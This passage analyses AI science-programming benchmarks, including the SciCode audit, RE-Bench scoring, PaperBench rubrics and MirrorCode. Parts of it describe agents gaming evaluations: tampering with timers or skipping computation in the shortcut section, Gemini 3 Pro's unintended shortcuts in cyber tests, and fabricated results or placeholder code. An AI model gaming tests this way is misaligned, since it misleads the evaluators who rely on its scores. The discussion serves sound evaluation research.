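Hu and colleagues then ran twelve models on the original and corrected problems, providing the background and using the same harness both times. Scores marked with an asterisk are averages of three runs on an earlier version of the harness, and the others come from a single run.

| Model | Subproblems, original | Subproblems, corrected | Main problems, original | Main problems, corrected |
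|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.2% | 98.3% | 23.4% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.7% | 95.1% | 20.3% | 90.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.5% | 97.2% | 17.2% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 51.6% | 92.0% | 18.8% | 84.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.2% | 89.5% | 23.4% | 81.2% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 51.9% | 89.9% | 26.6% | 79.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.0% | 92.3% | 25.0% | 78.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 50.2% | 90.2%* | 17.2% | 78.1%* |
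| Muse Spark 1.1 | 59.9% | 91.3% | 23.4% | 76.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 60.3% | 89.2% | 21.9% | 76.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 50.2% | 84.3% | 15.6% | 70.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 45.3% | 83.7%* | 9.4% | 68.8%* |

All twelve models gained 29 to 40 points on subproblems and 53 to 70 on main problems. Luck in single runs can't explain gains this large, especially across every model, but it could explain many of the small differences between models.

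Correcting the problems also changed the models' ranking. Kimi K3 fell from first to tenth on subproblems, and Seed 2.1 Pro fell from first to sixth on main problems. GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview grew from two main problems to eight. The errors in the original test had therefore lowered every model's score and obscured real differences between models.

The corrected test may not separate the best models for long. With the background supplied, GPT-5.6 Sol failed only 5 of 287 functions, so a stronger model could score only slightly higher.

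### Without the background

The corrected problems are still difficult when the prompt leaves out the background. Hu and colleagues tested five models this way on the corrected version. The table gives their scores and the number of points each model lost compared with its score with the background:

| Model | Subproblems | Points lost | Main problems | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 12.5 | 65.6% | 25.0 |
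| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.5% | 16.7 | 51.6% | 35.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.9% | 10.4 | 57.8% | 20.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 68.1% | 22.1 | 46.4% | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 62.8% | 20.9 | 40.6% | 28.2 |

To find the causes, the researchers compared the programs that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote with and without the background. They reran the calculations and traced later failures to the step where they began. Four causes recurred: the models failed to piece together long derivations, got specialised facts wrong, used textbook equations instead of the stated ones, and made small programming errors.

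Only the failures caused by missing derivations and facts reflect gaps in scientific knowledge. A model that replaces the stated equations has the information it needs but doesn't use it, which could be a serious problem for a scientist working on a nonstandard method. Small programming errors are probably the easiest to fix, because an agent that can run its code might notice that the simulation isn't working properly. Hu and colleagues don't say how many failures each cause accounts for, so it's unclear how much higher such an agent would score.

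Flaws in the test may still cause some of the failures when models aren't shown the background. Several corrections concern conventions that appear only in the background. In the problem with the faulty rotation formula, for example, the background refers to a family of functions that scientists scale in different ways. Code that follows the convention of a standard Python library passes only one of seven test cases. Adding the right convention to the background doesn't help a model that never sees it. The scores of 80–83% may therefore understate what the three leading models can do without the background.

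### Did the corrections make the problems easier?

Scores could be higher on the corrected version because the original tests rejected good code, or because the new descriptions help models write code they couldn't have written before. Hu and colleagues partly separated these explanations by grading the models' old answers with the corrected tests. The models wrote those answers without seeing the new descriptions, so any gain came from the grading alone.

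| Model | Functions passed, original | Old answers, corrected tests | New answers, corrected problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 160 of 287 | 200 | 273 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 165 | 196 | 279 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 152 | 175 | 265 |
| GLM-5.2 | 144 | 168 | 242 |

Better grading alone raised GPT-5.5's score from 55.7% to 69.7% and the number of main problems it solved from 13 to 25. For the four models, it accounts for 20–35% of the total gain in functions solved. These figures are slightly too low because the corrections changed the inputs or outputs of 16 functions, so code that correctly followed the old descriptions can fail the new tests.

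The remaining 65–80% of the gain appeared only when the models wrote new answers to the corrected descriptions. Some of it may be chance, since a model can write different code on a second attempt. Most of it probably comes from the text added to the descriptions, so the case against the original benchmark depends heavily on whether that text states conventions or reveals the science the models were supposed to supply.

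Hu and colleagues maintain that the problems are as difficult as before. They say they added only constraints that a well-posed problem needs, and they made eight weak tests stricter. In the rotation problem, for instance, the original test cases accepted several wrong conventions, which four new cases now rule out. Many of the added constraints do only make the problem well posed. Telling a model whether to count from zero or one, or which sign to return in a QR factorisation, doesn't help it with the mathematics.

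The reviewers also found that the nanoparticle problem never stated the formula for the trap's stiffness, one of the three formulas that a solver has to get right. Their correction supplies it, probably in the background, since models that weren't given the background still got the stiffness wrong. The description of the fibre-laser problem now includes two missing physical formulas, the grid, the initial guess and the target accuracy. In a problem on heat flow, the reviewers specified how to advance the calculation in time.

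Scientists often make such choices themselves, and making them well is part of the skill. The original test didn't measure that skill either, because it accepted only its curators' choices. A fair test would accept any sound choice, as some of the redesigned tests now do. The corrected benchmark better measures whether a model can carry out a fully specified calculation, but it leaves the model fewer decisions than a researcher would face.

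### Evidence from outside the audit

All the reviewers co-wrote the paper, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their checks do not replace a blind review by outsiders. The second specialist knew what the first had found and only confirmed or rejected it, so there is no measure of how often two experts would find the same errors independently. The reviewers also had an incentive to find many errors, since that would make their result more striking. The public log reduces this concern because a physicist can check a sign or a missing factor without trusting the reviewers.

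*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) provides some independent evidence of errors in SciCode. In the study, an OpenAI model reviewed functions that an Anthropic model had written for SciCode and flagged many that pass the benchmark's tests. In a sample of 20 flags, some identified real differences between the code and the description. Others resulted from contradictions in SciCode's instructions or from tests too weak to tell different outputs apart.

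Dong's findings support the claim that SciCode contains such errors, but not the figure of 192. Every function in the sample had passed, so the sample can't show how often the tests reject correct code. Dong didn't determine which objections were right, and cites the audit by Hu and colleagues without repeating it.

SciCode users have reported on the project's public issue tracker that some tolerances are too strict and some reference solutions fail their own tests. Either problem could cause correct code to be rejected. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis raised its time limit for running a function from 60 to 300 seconds because it had been failing code that was slow but correct. The time limit was part of the company's harness, so correcting SciCode's problems would not have fixed this.

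### Where the ceiling lies

GPT-5.6 Sol's results give a rough estimate of the highest attainable score on the original benchmark. The model can evidently write about 98.3% of the functions when the problems are sound, but it got credit for only 58.2% on the original. Dividing the second figure by the first gives about 59%, the score a flawless solver would get if it made the same choices as GPT-5.6 Sol where the descriptions left details unspecified. That is very close to the cluster of scores from mid-2026.

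Another solver could do better, because many of the errors let some correct answers pass. In the QR problem, a model passes if it happens to apply the last reflection. Hu and colleagues found no errors that would reject a correct answer in 132 of the 287 functions. A solver that passed only those 132 would score 46%. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 167 functions, so at least 35 of them had such an error.

The same division for Kimi K3, which passed 60.3% of the original functions and 89.2% of the corrected ones, gives 68%. Results for the twelve models range from 54% to 68%. The estimate assumes that a model's own mistakes are spread evenly over sound and faulty functions, which may not be true, but it suggests a ceiling of around 60% for a solver that doesn't know the curators' conventions and in the high 60s for one that tends to share them. The ceiling for main problems is much lower, about 25% for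 GPT-5.6 Sol by the same method, because one rejected function fails the whole problem.

The best models could write most of the code in the missing 40% once the problems were properly stated, so the plateau is weak evidence of the models' limits.

### Why later models score higher

In autumn 2026, websites that collect benchmark results listed SciCode scores of 63.1% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 66.9% for Claude Opus 5.5. These figures are second-hand, so they deserve less weight than the others in this section. If they are right, scores have risen above the cluster, even though the original problems still contain the errors.

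The strongest evidence is for a change in the grading. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis extended its time limit, began running each program in isolation, and regraded its results. The longer limit and the isolation should both raise scores, because fewer correct programs will be marked wrong. Any difference between a score of 60% from July and one from the autumn may therefore reflect new grading as well as new models. The regraded score of Claude Fable 5 would show how much of the three-point rise to its successor comes from the longer limit.

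Improvement in the models could also explain most of the reported rise, without any leak. Claude Fable 5 still failed about a tenth of the corrected functions. A successor that wrote all of them correctly and matched the original test's conventions as often as Claude Fable 5 did would score about 66% on the original test.

A third possibility is that the models learned SciCode's conventions in training. The test has been public since 2024, and developers who train on discussions of it, or on similar code, could produce models that predict what its curators wanted. The rerun is consistent with this, since the three models with the highest subproblem scores on the original, Kimi K3, Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Fable 5, gained the least from the corrections. They seem to have matched the original gold answers unusually well, given how they did on the corrected problems. But three models are not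 many, and they may just be worse at following the added instructions.

Leaked answers would leave clearer evidence. In the problem on a laser beam passing through lenses, the reviewers tried four methods, and none reproduced the stored gold answer for the first function. It would be hard to explain how a model passed the original version of this test unless it had seen the answer. Hu and colleagues published results for each function, so anyone can check their twelve models for such passes. They report no sign of leaks, but they don't test for them in their paper, which came out before the autumn scores.

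Any leak will now be harder to rule out, because the audit's public log gives the conventions and corrected formulas for nearly every problem. The future of Artificial Analysis's series is also less certain, because in October 2026 the company dropped SciCode from its overall index, where it had a weight of 10%, and moved it to a list of legacy tests.

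## RE-Bench and hours-long research engineering

RE-Bench, the basis for Epoch AI's 2027 date, tests how much an agent can improve a measured result, such as a program's running time. Better results earn higher scores, unlike in SciCode, where a function either passes or fails.

### The tasks

Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced RE-Bench in 2024. It compares AI agents with human experts on research engineering for machine learning, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes. The benchmark has only seven tasks, each of which takes a person several hours. They include:

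- Optimize LLM Foundry, in which the agent speeds up a script that fine-tunes a language model, meaning that it trains an existing model further.
- Scaling Law Experiment, on how a model's performance depends on the computing power used to train it.
- Finetune GPT-2 for QA, on training an old language model to answer questions.
- Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest, on building software around a model so that it can solve contest problems in the programming language Rust.

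In the first task, the agent can change the script, time it, and use the result to decide what to change next. The Scaling Law Experiment, by contrast, hides the score from the agent.

### From seconds to a score

RE-Bench scores each solution relative to a human reference solution, which gets a 1. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) gives running times for the Optimize LLM Foundry task. The starting script takes 300 seconds, the human reference solution takes 94, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's solution takes 47.

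A natural scale gives the starting script 0 and the reference solution 1, but there is more than one way to place other times on it. If *t* is the running time in seconds, one option is to count the seconds saved, and another is to use logarithms, so that each halving of the time adds the same amount:

$$S_{\text{saved}} = \frac{300 - t}{300 - 94}, \qquad S_{\text{log}} = \frac{\ln(300/t)}{\ln(300/94)}$$

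A simpler scale ignores the starting script and compares speeds, with $S_{\text{speed}} = 94/t$. The three scales agree about the reference solution but not about Gemini 3.1 Pro's script:

| Scale | Start (300 s) | Reference (94 s) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (47 s) | Limit as *t* approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds saved | 0 | 1 | 1.23 | 1.46 |
| Logarithm | 0 | 1 | 1.60 | None |
| Speed | 0.31 | 1 | 2.00 | None |

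Google DeepMind describes the result as double the human baseline score, which fits only the speed scale and may just mean that the script runs twice as fast as the reference. The difference matters for the overall result. Changing one score from 2.00 to 1.60 lowers a five-task average by 0.08, and changing it to 1.23 lowers the average by 0.15.

Running times also depend on the hardware. If an evaluator used a chip that was twice as fast but kept the old reference time of 94 seconds, a script no better than the reference would finish in 47 seconds and score 2 on the speed scale. *AutoLab* (2026), which introduces a newer benchmark of hours-long optimisation tasks, addresses this by calibrating the measurements behind its scale for specific hardware.

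### Why Epoch AI set the maximum at 1.5

Scores can exceed 1 because the reference is one person's good solution, not necessarily the best possible one. To find the maximum score for the fine-tuning script, someone would have to write a version and show that no other could be faster. Nobody has done this, so RE-Bench's maximum attainable score is unknown.

Epoch AI had to choose a maximum score because it was fitting an S-shaped curve, which levels off at a maximum. It treated an average score of 1.5 as 100%, which it called the low end of the estimated maximum. It argued that the exact value had little effect on the extrapolation because the benchmark was not yet near saturation.

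To score 1.5, the fine-tuning script would have to run in about 53 seconds on the logarithmic scale and 63 seconds on the speed scale. On the scale that counts seconds saved, 1.5 is impossible, because even a script that took no time would score only 1.46. An average of 1.5 doesn't require every task to reach 1.5, though, because high scores on some tasks can make up for lower ones on others.

The choice of maximum matters more now that scores have risen. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average across tasks was 1.27, which is 85% of a maximum of 1.5 but 64% of a maximum of 2. Depending on the maximum, the benchmark could be nearly solved or have more than a third of its scale left. A higher maximum would make the saturation date later.

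### Sixteen attempts at each task

According to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google DeepMind runs five of RE-Bench's seven tasks, leaving out the GPT-2 and Rust tasks because they require internet access. It uses a lightly modified version of a METR harness called Modular. The agent has 32 hours per task, split into 16 separate two-hour attempts.

For most tasks, the score is the best result from the 16 attempts. This makes sense for a task like speeding up a script, because the agent or its user can time all 16 versions and keep the fastest. But it is a much more generous measure than pass@1, the usual score in SciCode. If each attempt has probability *p* of reaching some target, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the 16 reaches it is $1-(1-p)^{16}$:

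| Chance of success in one attempt | Chance of at least one success in 16 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 15% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 20% | 97% |

An agent that usually does badly can still get a high best-of-16 score. If 15 attempts score 0.4 and one scores 1.2, the best-of-16 score is 1.2, but the average is 0.45.

To estimate how much the score depends on luck, Google DeepMind ran 24 attempts at each task, repeatedly drew samples of 16 from them, and recorded the best score in each sample. If the samples were drawn with replacement, about half of them would include the single best attempt, so one exceptional run can have a large effect on the result.

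For the Scaling Law Experiment, Google DeepMind uses the agent's average score instead of its best, because the agent can't see its scores and so can't choose its best attempt.

Splitting the time into short attempts also changes what the benchmark measures. Epoch AI describes these as tasks that take a person about eight hours, but the agent starts again after two. It has to find a good solution in at least one of 16 attempts, and it never has to keep a line of work going for a full day or recover from a bad decision made six hours earlier.

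Repeated attempts may still be worthwhile if agents are cheap. According to Epoch AI, which cites Wijk and colleagues, the computing for the harder problems that AI had solved cost much less than a person's wages for the same work. That advantage shrinks if a user has to pay for many attempts to get one good result.

### Recent scores

Google DeepMind uses RE-Bench as a safety test, to see whether a model is getting close to automating the work of the company's AI researchers. In November 2025, it reported that Gemini 3 Pro did about as well as the Gemini 2.5 models on three of the five tasks and roughly twice as well on the other two, the Scaling Law Experiment and Optimize LLM Foundry.

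In February 2026, Google DeepMind reported average scores of 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It tested the newer model in Deep Think mode, which uses more computing power per problem, so some of the gain may come from the mode.

An average above 1 doesn't mean that a model can replace a research engineer. Google DeepMind considered Gemini 3 Pro "substantially below" the score at which the company would investigate further, even though the model's average matched the human reference solutions. The threshold must therefore be well above 1, and Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't reach it either.

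It also doesn't mean that a model beats the typical expert by that margin, because the scale is based on the reference solution rather than the human participants' results. Google DeepMind reused those results from the original study, so it compared models from late 2025 with people who took part in 2024 or earlier. Engineers with today's coding assistants would probably do better.

No public series of scores appears to continue Epoch AI's RE-Bench chart under the same conditions. Google DeepMind's figures cover one company's models and five of the seven tasks, and a score based on 16 two-hour attempts isn't comparable with one based on a single long attempt. *PostTrainBench* (2026) notes that researchers have combined RE-Bench with HCAST, a set of software tasks that people have also attempted. METR uses the combined set to estimate models' time horizon, the length of task they can complete.

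Newer benchmarks use a similar design with different tasks. *AutoLab* gives agents 2 to 12 hours, depending on the task. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compares seven models under the same range of time limits, all using Claude Code as the harness. Each task starts from a program that works but is deliberately inefficient or otherwise poor, and the score runs from 0 to 1. This solves the problem of the unknown maximum, but improvements to a solution that already scores 1 earn nothing. These results are better suited to comparing current models than to extending the RE-Bench trend.

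### When an agent takes a shortcut

An agent can raise its score without doing the task as intended. In a speed test, for example, it might interfere with the timer or skip part of the calculation. Taking the best of 16 attempts makes this more damaging, because a single successful shortcut can determine the score. If an agent cheated in 5% of its attempts, more than half of the sets of 16 would include at least one attempt in which it cheated.

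Scores without an upper limit add to the problem. If the grader accepts a script that skips most of the training and finishes in 3 seconds, the script scores about 4 on the logarithmic scale and 31 on the speed scale, enough to distort an average over five tasks. An evaluator would probably notice that result, but a shortcut that cuts the time from 60 seconds to 50 would be much harder to spot from the score alone.

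In Google DeepMind's cybersecurity tests, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges but found an unintended shortcut in two of them. Experts read the records of those attempts and judged that the model could probably have solved both challenges properly, so Google DeepMind counted them. Excluding them would have lowered the score to 9 out of 12. The company doesn't mention a similar review in its account of the RE-Bench results, so readers can't tell whether shortcuts affected those results.

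### RE-Bench as evidence about scientific software

Epoch AI groups RE-Bench with SciCode, but the two test different kinds of work. In RE-Bench's Optimize LLM Foundry task, the starting script already defines the calculation, and the agent can measure whether each change helps. SciCode's nanoparticle problem requires the model to work out the right formulas without a score to guide it. An agent could write and run 16 different Hamiltonians without learning which one to keep.

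Some scientific programming resembles RE-Bench in that the agent can test its program and improve it. A physicist who has a correct but slow program for the Haldane map could ask an agent to make it faster, then compare the new output with the old. An agent debugging an Ising simulation could likewise check its results against the known transition temperature. RE-Bench is reasonable evidence of how well agents do this kind of work.

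It is weaker evidence for programs that calculate something new. A known result may cover only part of what such a program does, and a wrong program can sometimes reproduce it. For example, a Haldane program that omits the $d_0$ term still gives the correct Chern numbers. Epoch AI notes a similar problem with unreliable agents, which could be especially hard to use in research and development because people often can't check results there as easily as in web development.

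Google DeepMind and Epoch AI also use RE-Bench to support opposite kinds of conclusion. Google DeepMind argues that the benchmark covers only a narrow part of AI research, so a model that does poorly on it is unlikely to speed up the field much. This inference is sensible, because a model that fails the easier, well-defined tasks will probably fail at the whole job too. Epoch AI treats rising scores as a sign that models will be able to do broader work. That inference is riskier, because skill at machine learning may not carry over to physics or chemistry.

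The best test would be whether the same models improve on both benchmarks. In one such comparison from Google DeepMind, the RE-Bench average rose from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro to 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the SciCode score rose only from 56% to 59%. The small rise on SciCode may not mean that scientific programming is improving more slowly, because the benchmark's faulty problems held most models to around 60%, and even a large improvement could have produced the same result.

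## Benchmarks that ask for whole papers, analyses and programs

SciCode requires separate functions, and RE-Bench supplies a working program to improve. Writing complex scientific software also involves planning a program, dividing it into parts and making the parts work together, and several other benchmarks require more of this work. MMSciCode requires one function but sets it inside a real research project. ScienceAgentBench and parts of AstaBench require a data analysis, PaperBench requires the code behind a whole paper, and MirrorCode requires a complete program.

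A benchmark's difficulty depends as much on how precisely it specifies the task as on how much code it requires. A model may do better at writing thousands of lines when it can look up exactly what they must do than at writing twenty lines from a vague description.

### One function in a research project

*MMSciCode* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) consists of 624 functions from the code behind 285 research papers. Experts picked an algorithm from each paper, found the function that implements it, and removed the function's code. The model has to write the missing code. The missing functions average 54 lines, and the longest has 817.

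The papers come from the journal *Nature Communications* and ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Nearly half of the functions (290) are from biology, 167 are from computer science and 101 are from the physical sciences, a very different mix from SciCode's. Most of the functions are in Python, but 92 are in R and 44 in C or C++.

Besides a short description of the function, the prompt contains the surrounding code and about 3,000 words of material from the paper, including formulas and key points about the implementation. This is close to SciCode with the background provided, except that the new function also has to fit into a project someone else designed.

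The harness grades the model's function by inserting it into the original project and running about seven unit tests, the same kind of test SciCode uses. The tests cover both the paper's own examples and edge cases.

The experts confirmed that each original function passes all its tests. This check would have caught some of SciCode's errors, such as gold answers that nobody can reproduce, but it doesn't show that a different correct function would pass. The original function will pass even if a test depends on a sign convention that is missing from the prompt. Two experts reviewed every problem, but experts also reviewed SciCode's problems, and many unstated conventions remained.

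### What running the code adds

Among models that wrote the function in one go, GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 59.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 55.6% this way, and 88.8% when Xia and colleagues ran it as an agent in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. That 33-point gain is larger than the rise in the best SciCode subproblem score between late 2024 and mid-2026.

The agent never saw the tests that decided its score. It could write its own checks, run the function on small inputs and repair what failed. The kinds of mistake that models made suggest why this helps so much:

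| Type of error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Code that doesn't fit the software environment, such as a call to a missing package | 33% |
| Misunderstood algorithm | 19% |
| Ordinary programming mistake | 18% |
| Wrong data structure or array shape | 14% |
| Missing scientific knowledge | 9% |
| Other | 7% |

Environment errors, programming mistakes and wrong data structures make up 65% of all errors, and many of them produce an error message as soon as the code runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 44.4% of the functions without an agent harness. If its errors were split among the types in the same proportions and an agent fixed all three types, its score would rise to about 84%. The actual agent scored slightly higher, so it probably corrected some misunderstood algorithms too.

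Besides running the code, an agent can open other files in the project and see how they call the missing function, which may reveal the shape of an array or the units of an input. Xia and colleagues attribute most of the gain to checking and revising, but their experiment doesn't separate that effect from the effect of reading more files. They also capped the length of the other models' answers, while Claude Code managed its own limits. Testing an agent that could read the whole project but not run anything would show how much reading and running each contribute.

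A similar practical obstacle probably lowered the C and C++ scores. Without an agent harness, 18 of the 23 models solved either 5 or 6 of the 44 functions, although their Python scores ranged from 35% to 63%. With the Claude Code harness, Sonnet 4.6 solved 35. Most of the functions probably had some requirement of the project or compiler that a model couldn't guess from the prompt, since the scores would likely have varied more if the science were the problem.

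### How the agent compares with people

Xia and colleagues recruited six specialists, one for each discipline, and gave each five problems from their field. Working from memory, the specialists solved 18 of the 30 problems (60.0%). With textbooks and online material, they solved 26 (86.7%). They then used the reference answers to correct their remaining mistakes and reached 28 (93.3%).

The best agent scored 88.8%, slightly ahead of the 86.7% scored by people with ordinary reference material. The human figure counts every discipline equally, and the agent's score is 91.6% when averaged the same way. Xia and colleagues conclude that the best agent still lags behind human experts, but that is true only of the last comparison, in which the people had seen the answers.

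These differences are too small to establish who is better. With 26 successes in 30 attempts, a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 70% to 95%, and that calculation ignores that only one person represents each discipline. The agent appears to have done about as well as a specialist who had a few hours to work in somebody else's code. That is still a strong result, because the agent covered all six fields and each specialist had to cover only one.

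### Analyses from a written request

Data analysis tasks usually leave more decisions to the model. In ScienceAgentBench, which Ziru Chen and colleagues published in 2025, the model must write a complete program file rather than a single function. Xia and colleagues list the benchmark as having 44 examples, but this is probably the number of source papers, not tasks. They also classify its evaluation as not fully objective.

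Such work is hard to grade by comparing numbers. Suppose a program has to average four daily measurements, but the third is missing and the others are 10, 12 and 20. A program that skips the gap gets 14, and one that fills it with the midpoint of its neighbours gets 14.5. Either choice could be reasonable, depending on why the value is missing, but a test with SciCode's usual tolerance would accept only one. Whoever sets the task must specify the method, accept several answers, or have somebody judge the reasoning.

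AstaBench, from the research institute Ai2, is much broader. Its more than 2,400 problems fall into four categories: understanding scientific literature, writing and running code, analysing datasets, and taking a research idea from start to finish, so its overall score only partly measures programming. Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026) reports that the best overall score rose from about 53% in August 2025 to 58.0% in April 2026, when Claude Opus 4.7 took the lead.

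Different models lead in different categories, so the overall score is an imperfect measure of progress in scientific programming. GPT-5.5 came first among the newly tested models in both coding and data analysis, despite an overall score of only 52.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly worse than its predecessor on coding, and most of its overall gain came from the start-to-finish projects. Top scores rose substantially in coding from the first round of results, but only moderately in data analysis.

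In the hardest set of start-to-finish projects, an agent must turn a research idea into working code and a written report. In 2025 Ai2's best agent often completed 60–70% of the steps, but it completed every step in only 3% of the tasks. An agent can complete most steps and still rarely finish a project, just as a model can pass many of SciCode's subproblems but solve few of its main problems. If a project had eight steps and the agent had a 65% chance of passing each, independently of the others, it would complete all eight about 3% of the time.

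### Rebuilding a paper and grading with a rubric

PaperBench covers 20 machine-learning papers. The agent works from each paper without its code, and has to choose the program's structure, fill in details the paper omits, and run the experiments. In this respect PaperBench is closer than MMSciCode to what Epoch AI forecasts, but, like RE-Bench, it covers only machine learning.

A repository of this size could fail in dozens of places and still contain useful work. A single pass or fail would hide that, so PaperBench uses a rubric, a list of separate requirements that a language model checks. In an invented example, a rubric for one paper has three branches. The code for the paper's method counts for half the score, and the experiments and the results count for a quarter each:

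| Branch | Weight | Requirements met | Branch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code for the method | 2 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| Running the experiments | 1 | 1 of 2 | 0.50 |
| Matching the paper's results | 1 | 0 of 3 | 0 |

If every requirement within a branch counts equally, the total is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.75 + 1 \times 0.50 + 1 \times 0}{2 + 1 + 1} = 0.50.$$

The agent gets half the credit without reproducing any results. If the weights were 1, 1 and 2, the same work would score 0.31. A rubric score therefore depends on a judgment about how much each part matters, and a score of 50% doesn't mean that the agent reproduced half of the papers.

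The score also depends on the grader. Suppose an agent has met 20% of a rubric's requirements. The language model recognises 90% of these but also wrongly accepts 20% of the unmet ones. It then agrees with a perfect expert on 82% of the requirements:

$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.82.$$

That seems respectable, yet the score it gives is

$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.34,$$

far above the true 20%. Grading more requirements doesn't remove this error, because the mistakes mostly go in one direction. With the same grader, a flawless repository would score only 90%. To judge a model grader, a reader needs to know how often it wrongly accepts work and how often it wrongly rejects it, since an overall rate of agreement can hide a large bias.

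Changing the grader can also change scores. If the grader in this example wrongly accepted only 5% of the unmet requirements, the score would fall from 34% to 22% with no change in the agent's work. Ai2 had to change graders in AstaBench after providers retired the language models it used for grading. The new grader for start-to-finish projects was noticeably stricter and more reliably penalised fabricated results and placeholder code, which only marks where real code should go. Ai2 regraded the results on its public leaderboard to keep agents comparable. Otherwise, a chart of scores over time would have shown a false decline.

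Ai2 also warns that a Claude model grades these projects, in the category where Claude Opus 4.7 has its clearest lead. A model might give higher scores to work that resembles its own. Ai2 doesn't report testing for this, so the lead is less certain than one based on unit tests would be.

### When the paper comes with its code

CORE-Bench gives the agent a paper's code. In the hardest version, the agent must install the necessary libraries, run the code, and answer questions about the output and figures. Even a perfect score would therefore be little evidence that an agent can write software from a description.

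Princeton's HAL team, which runs the leaderboard, has declared the benchmark solved. The scores on *CORE-Bench Hard* are multiples of 1/45, which implies 45 tasks. All of the last large gain came with the same model, Claude Opus 4.5:

| Claude Opus 4.5 | Tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best result in the older harnesses | 19 of 45 | 42.2% |
| Updated harness with Claude Code | 35 of 45 | 77.8% |
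| The same run after manual grading | 43 of 45 | 95.5% |

On these figures, the updated harness accounts for 16 of the 24 additional tasks, and corrected grading accounts for the other 8. This split is approximate because the leaderboard gives a manual grade only for the newest run. The grader may also have rejected correct answers on some of the 26 tasks that the model failed in the older harness.

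How much a harness helps depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.2% with Claude Code and at most 44.4% in the other harnesses. But Claude Opus 4.1 scored 42.2% with Claude Code and 51.1% in what appears to be the older harness. Running every model in the same harness makes them simpler to compare, but it may not show what each one can do.

A model with a score of 42.2% could already do nearly all of the tasks, although before the new run even the best models on the leaderboard appeared to fail about half of them. This makes a trend in scores hard to extrapolate, because a better harness can make the score jump without a new model.

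### Whole programs with a working original

MirrorCode has the largest tasks of these benchmarks. Epoch AI developed it with METR, which also funded it, as Rein (2026), in *MirrorCode*, notes. An agent must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The 25 programs include file utilities, compression tools, interpreters for programming languages and bioinformatics software. The agent has no internet access and works with three sources of information, which Epoch AI describes as together forming a precise specification:

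- documentation for the original program
- example tests
- a copy of the original program, which the agent can run on any input but can't open to read its code.

Access to a running copy of the original program has a large effect on what the benchmark measures. In the two-particle example from SciCode's nanoparticle problem, a model that leaves out the neighbours' pull gets a frequency of 1.000. If it could run the original with the same values, it would get 1.049, and doubling the coupling from 0.1 to 0.2 would give 1.095. The squares of these two frequencies are 1.1 and 1.2, so the model could infer that the coupling adds directly to the stiffness, even if the documentation left this out.

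MirrorCode therefore only partly tests whether an agent can implement a program from a description. It tests whether the agent can organise a large program and persist until every detail matches, when it can run the original to check what the program should do. A scientist who wants a new program has no such original. The closest scientific equivalent is replacing an old program that still runs, but researchers would often have its source code too.

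In an Epoch AI podcast recorded before the release, the benchmark's main developer, Tom Adamczewski, similarly said its purpose is to find out whether an AI system can build anything in software if people tell it very precisely what to do. For research software, working out such precise instructions is often a large part of the job.

### Grading by exact output

To pass a MirrorCode test, the new program must print exactly the same characters as the original, including any error messages. Printing 0.10 where the original prints 0.1 fails. This is fair because the agent can check the format against the original. Exact matching also avoids the tolerances that cause trouble in SciCode and the judgement that a rubric requires.

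The same rule would work badly for many scientific programs. Rounding can make two correct programs differ in the last few digits, and a grader that compares every printed digit would mark one of them wrong. A version of MirrorCode for fluid dynamics or quantum chemistry would probably need numerical tolerances, and would then have some of the problems that affected SciCode.

Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, and on average about a third are hidden from the agent, so it can't pass by storing the expected answers in a table. The harness also moves the finished code to an environment without the original program, to stop it from calling the original. *ProgramBench* (2026), a similar benchmark, bans wrappers around the original program and searching for its source code. Epoch AI tested its own safeguards by telling agents to cheat, and none succeeded with the current harness.

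An agent solves a task only if its program passes every test. Even a program with a 99.9% chance of passing each of 2,000 independent tests would pass them all only about 14% of the time.

### What agents have rebuilt

At the full release in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. All the models had little trouble with the small programs, but none solved any of the largest. Even failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests. Epoch AI estimated that leading models from a year earlier would have solved about 30% of the tasks.

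Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. The best versions passed all but one of 2,001 tests, and the failed test involved a rarely used command for editing dates. Under the benchmark's rule, the task still counts as unsolved, although a biologist might never notice the difference.

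Epoch AI estimates that a software engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild gotree, but no engineer seems to have tried the task under the same conditions. In the podcast, Adamczewski said his estimates of how long a human would take were guesses with no data behind them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives an estimate of weeks to months for the hardest programs. These figures indicate how large the programs are, but they can't replace a human baseline like the one in MMSciCode.

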